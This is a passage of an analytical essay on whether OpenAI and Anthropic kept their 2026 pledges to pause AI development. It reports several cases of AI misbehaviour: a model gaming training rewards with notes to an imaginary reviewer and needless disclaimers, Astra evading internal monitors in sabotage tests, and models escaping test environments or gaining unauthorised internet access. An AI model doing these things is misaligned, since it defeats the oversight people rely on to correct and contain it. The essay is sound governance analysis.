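OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account eleven days later. The two-week pause was over, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did "a significant number" of tasks involving Astra or cybersecurity. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and Forlini reported that work on products and other research did too. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said of the hold in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that however long it took to meet the new requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

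OpenAI reported that these measures delayed its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. Staff are supposed to stop the activity if they can't establish within thirty minutes that a serious alarm from the monitors is false.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it formally designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened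 operating system from an ordinary user's account.

In the same post, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* described a product limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, and blocked from creating exploits. A small group of testers would get the advanced functions first, followed by approved users of a programme for defenders.

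The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had further filters to catch some of the rest. OpenAI also ran tests, modelled on the Hugging Face breach, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the reasoning that monitors read. When testers told it to evade the company's internal monitors, one of the main protections OpenAI had added in August, it sometimes succeeded during sabotage tasks. A week after the release, OpenAI amended the report to stress that finding no failures in its alignment tests didn't establish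 that Astra would be reliable elsewhere.

### What the incident stopped and what the evaluation stopped

The two causes overlapped in time, and press coverage often merged them. Forlini's article, for instance, mentioned the two-week pause alongside the framework's promise to halt, as though the promise had led to the pause. But OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to secure its research systems.

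| Measure | Main cause, from OpenAI's own accounts |
|---|---|
| Suspension of runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The July incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, including some for Astra | The July incident |
| Hold on the largest training run, lifted on 28 August | Both |
| Pause of Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | The Astra evaluation |
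| Monitoring of all Astra use that involved tools | The Astra evaluation |
| Delay to release and limits on cybersecurity functions | Mostly the Astra evaluation |

OpenAI didn't separate the causes either. It told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in that day's post it dated several of them to the days immediately after the breach. The post is more detailed and probably more reliable. The hold on the large run for future versions of Astra is hard to attribute to any one cause, because OpenAI cited the incident, the evaluation and rapid progress in its research together.

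The framework has no clause about incidents like the one in July. The two-week pause is evidence that OpenAI will stop valuable work after a frightening event, but not that it will stop when a test result crosses a threshold. The only evidence on that is its response to the evaluation, which was milder. OpenAI stopped the Astra work that was not secure enough, let the rest continue, and delayed the release by a few weeks.

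### When did OpenAI specify a Critical standard?

The halt clause applied from the moment Astra reached Critical until OpenAI had specified Critical standards. Both ends of that period are uncertain.

On a strict reading, the pledge to halt could have taken effect with the formal designation on 1 September. By then OpenAI had announced its safeguards and restarted the large run, so there was nothing left to halt. The pledge could also have taken effect on 7 August, when OpenAI couldn't rule Critical out. The September date fits the framework's wording slightly better, since the table refers to models that have reached the level, but the August date fits OpenAI's practice. In its document for regulators, OpenAI described treating models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, and it put the stricter controls on Astra in place at once.

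There are three candidates for the end of the period:

- On 7 August OpenAI listed stricter controls and paused whatever fell short of them. If that list was a Critical standard, OpenAI had specified it by the morning after reaching its conclusion, and the clause required a halt of less than a day.
- On 18 August it described requirements that it had "defined and started implementing" over the preceding weeks. If these were the standard, the clause required a halt of up to eleven days, during which OpenAI continued some work on Astra.
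- On 1 September it published a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. They must robustly prevent attackers from using the model for serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. If this was the standard, OpenAI restarted its largest run four days too early.

The September text comes closest to what the clause seems to call for, because it is the only one that sets out what safeguards for a model of Astra's ability must achieve. But it doesn't set a minimum passing score. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the trick requests but didn't say what rate would have been too low. OpenAI may have had detailed internal standards much earlier, in which case it could have complied fully without outsiders being able to tell.

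The order of events only partly fits the earlier prediction that a company trying to avoid delay will declare a threshold crossed once its safeguards are ready. The formal designation fits, since it came four days after the restart and two days before the release. But the announcement of 7 August came when OpenAI had preliminary results, an unreleased flagship model and safeguards that it considered inadequate. OpenAI could have called the evidence inconclusive and kept testing in private, but it went public within a day. This is probably the best evidence in the episode that the framework, or at least the people applying it, constrained the company.

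### A framework that OpenAI has outgrown

On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds OpenAI had imagined in a document dating mostly from 2023. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model got that far, but was instead revising it while applying it, with a finished model awaiting release. It still released Astra under the old text, and appears not to have published a new version by early December.

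The people responsible for the framework may also have changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. If the report was correct, OpenAI disbanded the team about a week before the company's first Critical finding.

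OpenAI has changed its practice without revising its framework. In November it described a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of development or use, and a rule that frontier training takes place without live internet access. It also wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations, whereas the 2025 framework made the group responsible for reviewing every covered deployment. The new wording could reflect a looser requirement or careless drafting, and there is no way to know which without a revised framework.

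On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), covered OpenAI's later disclosure. OpenAI also halted work this time, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days. This was shorter than the two-week pause in July but seems to have been broader, since it included evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged a competitive disadvantage when it later proposed that developers agree on shared limits, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

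### Kept, kept in part, or replaced by judgment

The case that OpenAI kept its pledge rests on the literal wording. It had to halt until it specified standards, it announced stricter requirements almost at once, and it stopped the work that fell short of them. It released the model only after concluding that the safeguards were sufficient, a decision the pledge left to OpenAI. But on this reading the pledge required very little. A halt that ends when the company writes down new requirements is like the undemanding treaties that Downs and colleagues discussed, which states comply with easily. Hardly anyone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would have expected development to continue in every environment that was secure enough.

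If the pledge means what most readers would think it means, OpenAI kept it in part. Some Astra work stopped and some didn't, while the company was still defining the requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on the first day that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Slowing down isn't what the clause required, but it is a sensible response to a possibly dangerous model, and a complete halt might have blocked the safety work that OpenAI moved to secure systems first.

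The remaining possibility is that OpenAI's leaders did what they thought prudent and would have done much the same without a halt clause. In its statement of 7 August, OpenAI described the framework as "a guide" for tracking capabilities and planning a response, and didn't mention a duty to halt. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That is a promise to use judgment, which is much looser than the promise in the table. The stops of July and September also fit this explanation, because no capability threshold prompted either.

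OpenAI partly kept its pledge, and judgment calls probably explain most of the reason. The framework still seems to have mattered. It required staff to assess Astra's results against the Critical level, and the company announced within a day that it couldn't rule that level out. Without a published Critical level, OpenAI might have described the same results as an impressive advance in cybersecurity and said nothing about danger.

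Readers of the 2025 text could have predicted that OpenAI would issue a public warning, add safeguards and delay the release. The text also suggested that development would stop, but it did not, and nothing in the text indicated that the delay would last weeks rather than months. Model escapes were a better predictor of stoppages. Twice in 2026 a model got out of its test environment or onto the internet, and both times OpenAI stopped a large part of its most advanced training for between eleven days and two weeks.

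## Anthropic's pledge to pause, its removal, and the company's later conduct

When Astra's test results came in, OpenAI's framework still included a promise to halt. Anthropic, the first developer to publish such a promise, had withdrawn its own on 24 February 2026. It then spent much of the year stopping, delaying or undoing parts of its work, although it no longer had a published commitment to do so.

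### A promise built on safety levels

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, this meant Anthropic would pause both development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

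Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and theft of the weights, and applied to models that could, for example, help people with ordinary technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it understood such capable models better. The promise was therefore less clear about the levels at which a pause was most likely than about ASL-3.

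In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some of the specified test tasks without amending the policy, left basic prompting techniques out of some tests, and in one area hadn't designed its tests to establish the safety buffer it had promised. All four seem minor. Anthropic responded to two of them by loosening the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed buffer with an informal estimate. It argued, plausibly, that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

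### ASL-3 and Claude Opus 4

The promise first applied in May 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It released the model on 22 May with ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

Anthropic had published non-binding plans for these protections seven months earlier. It planned to decide case by case who could use a model with weaker safeguards. Classifiers, separate AI models that screen questions and answers in real time, would cut off dangerous exchanges. Slower monitors would check conversations afterwards, and staff would quickly patch any jailbreak, a trick for getting around the safeguards. Anthropic would grant access to the weights only temporarily and with a colleague's approval.

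The protections Anthropic put in place look much like those in the plan. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists classifiers, access controls for exempted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls. Anthropic says it developed the classifiers to comply with its policy. If so, the policy produced the kind of benefit Karnofsky expected.

But Anthropic had also changed the promise on 14 May, eight days before the release, by narrowing the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new version excluded every state-compromised insider and every sophisticated insider, so Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights from a skilled employee acting alone.

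Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on theft being very unlikely, because a thief who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model.

In an earlier change that got less attention, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that commitment, it should have had tests for ASL-4 by the time it built an ASL-3 model. Its reason was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

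Anthropic appeared to have met the commitments in the text in force on 22 May. The early March text would also have required tests for ASL-4 and protection against a wider range of insiders, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have met either requirement. Anthropic had no need to consider a pause, because the safeguards were ready. It later described their cost to the company as reasonable.

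### Version 3.0

Nine months later Anthropic dropped the pledge, explaining that its tests had not produced the clear answers it had hoped for. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

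Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but found that politics had moved toward competitiveness and growth instead. It feared that one company might be unable to meet the higher levels, and cited a report by RAND, a research institute, that describes the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), also argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the situation in which Tarn, in the earlier example, loses 6 by pausing. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

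The timing fits the prediction that companies will revise their plans before a foreseeable trigger. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that its judgment was more subjective than it would have liked. Version 3.0 replaces that threshold with a much higher one, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

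Anthropic probably didn't remove its promise to pause to avoid the immediate consequences of AI R&D-4. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk from misaligned models, and Anthropic had already volunteered to write similar reports. The promise to pause at later levels was more demanding, and Anthropic removed it when those levels were getting closer.

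Four things replaced it:

- Anthropic split its safeguards into those it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and those it recommends for the whole industry. The second list is much stricter, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and describes the goals as "not hard commitments".
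- Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models' dangers and on whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.
- Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the new AI research threshold, and if the public version leaves out important information. They see a nearly complete text and publish their comments, but they can't block anything.

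In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment "as needed," but only in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own protections aren't as good. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

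A pause has the smallest downside in these situations. The appendix contains no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when Tarn would refuse to pause. It also applies only to models that cross the AI research threshold, so the ability to help design a new biological weapon wouldn't by itself trigger a delay.

### Whether Anthropic was entitled to change its mind

Critics objected that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding, and the company's own documents support the critics. Version 2.2 calls the policy a public commitment, and when Anthropic made its rules more flexible in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had said all along that the policy would change as the company learned more. But a reader in 2024 would probably have expected Anthropic to introduce new thresholds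 and tests while keeping that commitment.

Anthropic defended the change by saying it had been open about it. The company said it could have kept the promise in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It thought admitting that it could no longer make the promise was better than breaking it silently.

This is a good answer as far as honesty is concerned. Openness also helps forecasters, who can revise their forecasts when a company announces that it has dropped a promise but may not notice when it keeps the promise in name only.

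This answer is weaker for people who had already relied on the promise. Anthropic says the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months and helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. Like Tarn, Anthropic had received much of the benefit of its promise by February 2026, and it dropped the promise before it had to pause. It could have done so in good faith, as the government did in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example.

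In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that developers should sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made when a rule is about to be triggered, and thinks companies should accept "some actual costs even when we now think it is dumb". That would make commitments more credible, but would also lead to some pauses that turn out to be pointless. Anthropic's rewrite didn't meet this standard, because the company removed its commitment before making any such sacrifice.

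### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy four times by July. In version 3.1, of 2 April, it stated explicitly that it could still pause when the policy didn't require it to. In the current wording, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Any company is free to consider a pause, so this sentence does little to help predict whether Anthropic will pause.

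Version 3.2, later that month, strengthened outside oversight a little by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 narrowed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons from models that could significantly help a capable team to models that could replace the scarce experts such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to treat replacing experts as the main scenario but worried that Anthropic would overlook other ways a model could help.

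Version 3.4, dated 8 July, appears to be the latest. It requires Anthropic to give the complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. It also revised the AI research threshold, which Anthropic had already clarified in April. A company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress.

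The second route requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That pace must also be twice the fastest Anthropic has seen over an extended period without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain, because the gains multiply.

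After the July change, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI was speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down enough to keep overall progress steady, a case that had come up in discussion. This makes the threshold harder to cross, but the words "or expect" make it easier, because Anthropic can declare a crossing before the acceleration shows up in its data, as it did in November.

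### What Anthropic stopped in 2026

Some of Anthropic's stoppages began around the time of the rewrite, and most came after it.

| When | What Anthropic stopped, delayed or undid | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview | The model was learning to game its rewards |
| February to June | General release of Mythos | The model's hacking ability |
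| April | Changes to its training environments, for about a month | Faulty environments were outpacing the checks on them |
| August | Training in higher-risk environments, for several weeks | Models had got into real computer systems during tests |
| November to at least January 2027 | The start of training for its next model | More time for security and alignment work |

Anthropic probably sacrificed the most by delaying Mythos. It initially gave the preview version only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

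Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos is stronger evidence against the theory that companies won't pause alone than anything in OpenAI's record. But it wasn't a halt, since Anthropic and selected organisations were using the model. The theory also predicts that a company with a lead of several months can wait without falling behind. Readers of Anthropic's policy couldn't have foreseen the restriction, because version 3.0 has no threshold for hacking.

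The February and April measures were partly quality control. Anthropic trains models in environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and a model that finds a way to cheat the scoring learns to cheat. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the environments.

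By April Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than they could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's private reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze the company found problems in over 10% of the environments it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new product features.

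A company has commercial reasons to do much of this, because a model that cheats is a worse product. But the faults could also be dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and in simulations that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems.

In an April risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already admitted making errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It considered the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models. It also wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models", and by August it had a somewhat more capable model.

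### The August report and the August pause

Anthropic published its second regular Risk Report on 14 August, a week after OpenAI's announcement about Astra. The report covers the period up to 15 July and describes an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release the model. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

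Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have kept Model 2 internal because it thought the model too dangerous to release, or because it built the model for specialised internal work. Keeping it internal therefore isn't necessarily restraint. Anthropic could also still use it for research, which is the use that matters for the AI research threshold.

The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that two of Anthropic's four risk ratings had worsened, though neither rose above "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in its models. Anthropic did not commit to a pause.

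By then Anthropic had probably stopped some of its training. On 30 July it had disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside company's test environment gave them internet access by mistake. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic had removed the models' cybersecurity safeguards for these tests.

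In response, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused training in higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a monitor to detect and block escape attempts. When it described these measures on 31 August, most of this training had resumed, but training in some environments was still paused pending human review or a better monitor.

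The formal risk assessment and the incidents led to different responses within the same month. OpenAI's record was similar. It had recently paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic may also have lost less ground by pausing because a rival had just slowed down, but it didn't give this as a reason.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The August report also disclosed a failure in the protections that Anthropic had announced with Claude Opus 4. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with Anthropic's models over eleven months without the biological-weapons classifiers running, and Anthropic hadn't noticed. The company retroactively worsened its February rating of the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological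 weapons.

Contractors are easier to identify than members of the public, so the danger may have been small. But the classifiers were central to ASL-3, and version 3.0 includes a plan to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic published the report less than fifteen months after releasing Opus 4, so the gap must have begun within four months of that release and lasted for most of the time since.

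After its first trigger, Anthropic announced the right safeguard but did not apply it everywhere, apparently without anyone deciding to break the promise. A forecaster who asks only whether a company will choose to keep its word will miss such cases. Outsiders who check a company's announcements against its plan will miss them too, because in this case the two matched.

The newer policy deserves some credit for the disclosure. Anthropic gave up its strongest promise in February, but it also took on a duty to disclose, in each Risk Report, noteworthy cases in which its practice departed from the safeguards it had described. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, thought this one revealed a good deal of alarming information that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

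### November: a threshold without a duty to stop

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one is about where Anthropic's research is heading and the other is about a single model.

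Anthropic had been close to the threshold for some time. In August it estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the complete report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

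This was the most serious trigger event yet under the new policy. The policy includes plans for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development that other AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, systematic alignment assessments, and better internal testing of safeguards. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, finished the internal testing goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

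Anthropic's declaration partly fits the prediction that a company will wait until its safeguards are ready to declare that it has crossed a threshold, because some of the planned measures were in place. But Anthropic also had much less reason to avoid declaring than it would have had under its old policy. That policy would have required it to show that it had adequate safeguards or stop training, and ASL-4 might have required security that it didn't yet have. Under the new policy, a crossing mainly requires an outside review and work that Anthropic was already doing. These weaker consequences may have made the company more willing to say that it had crossed the threshold. Such a declaration is useful to outsiders, who would otherwise have to guess whether it had.

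At this point Anthropic was also delaying its next training run, by what turned out to be at least six weeks. In its first filing, on 26 October, it wrote that it had postponed the run to protect its weights better. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that the company had used the time to fix over 18,000 security issues, had postponed the full internal use of one frontier model, and had recently paused the general release of new ones. Amodei had said that no incident prompted the delay, and he didn't attribute it to the threshold either.

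Amodei also announced that, for the first 14 days after training any later model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. He recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), called the offer inadequate. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, as he assumed for the sake of argument, the rule would add twelve weeks in total.

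The new rule is short, but it specifies an action and a number of days, so it is a better basis for a forecast than a promise to consider pausing. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic still decides which research counts as safety work and which as capability work.

### Forecasting from a promise that may not last

Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and breaking its original promise. A forecaster in 2025 should have asked both whether the company would keep the promise and whether the promise would still be in force if the conditions for a pause were met.

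Suppose she had given the promise a 50% chance of lasting until Anthropic crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Suppose also that she had put the chance of a pause at that point at 80% if the promise was still in place and 20% if Anthropic had withdrawn it. Her overall forecast of a pause would have been 50%, well below the 80% she would have given if she had assumed the promise would not change. If Anthropic's conduct in 2026 then persuaded her to raise the chance of a pause without the promise from 20% to 60%, her overall forecast would rise to 70%. The promise would matter less to her because it would add only 20 percentage points to the chance of a pause, down from 60.

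She should raise that figure a lot if by a pause she means stopping part of the company's work for a few weeks, perhaps after an incident. She should raise it less if she means the kind of pause Anthropic promised before withdrawing the pledge, which was to stop training and releasing dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards, however long that took. Nothing Anthropic did in 2026 was as drastic. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. That November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

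Anthropic's beliefs and its competitive position may therefore be better guides to its conduct than its policy. Mowshowitz reads frameworks in roughly this way. He expects a developer to find a way around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to be cautious with an obviously risky model even if it crosses no threshold. The repeated changes to the thresholds give some support to the first expectation, and Mythos fits the second. But forecasting this way requires knowing what the company's leaders think, and they can change their minds more easily than they can change a published promise.

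Outsiders also have trouble checking voluntary pauses. The techtrenches.dev post points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the next training run or will see the run begin. The post still argues that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Anthropic hasn't published what would satisfy it, so outsiders will have no standard for judging a decision to start training in January.

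## Comparisons across companies

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their tests than most of their rivals, so their records may not be typical. Three studies have scored larger groups of companies. The first scores what companies disclose, the second scores the wording of their frameworks, and the third combines disclosure, wording and conduct. None of them systematically tracks what each company did after alarming results, so readers have to piece that together from individual cases.

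### What companies disclose about their promises

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to search their models for dangerous behaviour, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and can't do.

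*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence that each of the 16 companies met them, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two authors independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

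OpenAI's score doesn't mean that it kept 83% of its promises, because a company that did the work without publishing anything got a zero, although only one of the eight commitments required it to publish. Some of the credit is also doubtful. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, many because they had no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

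The differences between commitments are more informative than the ranking. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is similar to advertising them. On protecting the weights, eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) Companies may have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. But eight companies also scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy can't explain those scores, because a reward only works if people know about it, and cost doesn't explain them well either, because such programmes are fairly cheap.

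Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they changed because of their commitments, since outsiders can't tell which practices the companies would have adopted anyway. None of the eight commitments required a company to stop anything, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about whether a company would pause.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organisation SaferAI, scored only the text of the twelve published frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best text from its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The low scores aren't surprising, because the field is young and SaferAI deliberately chose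 a demanding standard.

One criterion was whether a framework has a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50%, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. OpenAI's policy still didn't cover withdrawing a model it had already released, and xAI promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

SaferAI also found that no framework set a measurable pass mark for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks, so OpenAI was typical in not having one for Astra.

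A score for a policy's wording can go out of date quickly. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's score includes credit for a pledge that the company has since withdrawn. Companies may also find it easier to make strong commitments if they don't expect to have to act on them. G42, an Abu Dhabi company that isn't among the developers of the most capable models, came third with 24%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, and noted that companies behind the frontier may face less pressure to carry out their promises.

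### Four weakened promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence that the institute had gathered by 3 June 2026 and sorted into 37 indicators. The evidence included frameworks, test scores, lawsuits over harm to users, and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index lists OpenAI's grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another because its average was so close to the boundary.

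Readers can't tell from such a grade whether a company kept a particular promise. The institute let reviewers weigh the indicators as they liked, kept their individual grades confidential, and had to assume that companies' official reports were true. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights.

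The reviewers' most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally. This claim is about published documents, so it depends less on the reviewers' outlook than their grades do. But the four changes differ considerably. Anthropic withdrew its pledge, while OpenAI kept the word "halt" but made it easier to resume work and added its clause about rivals.

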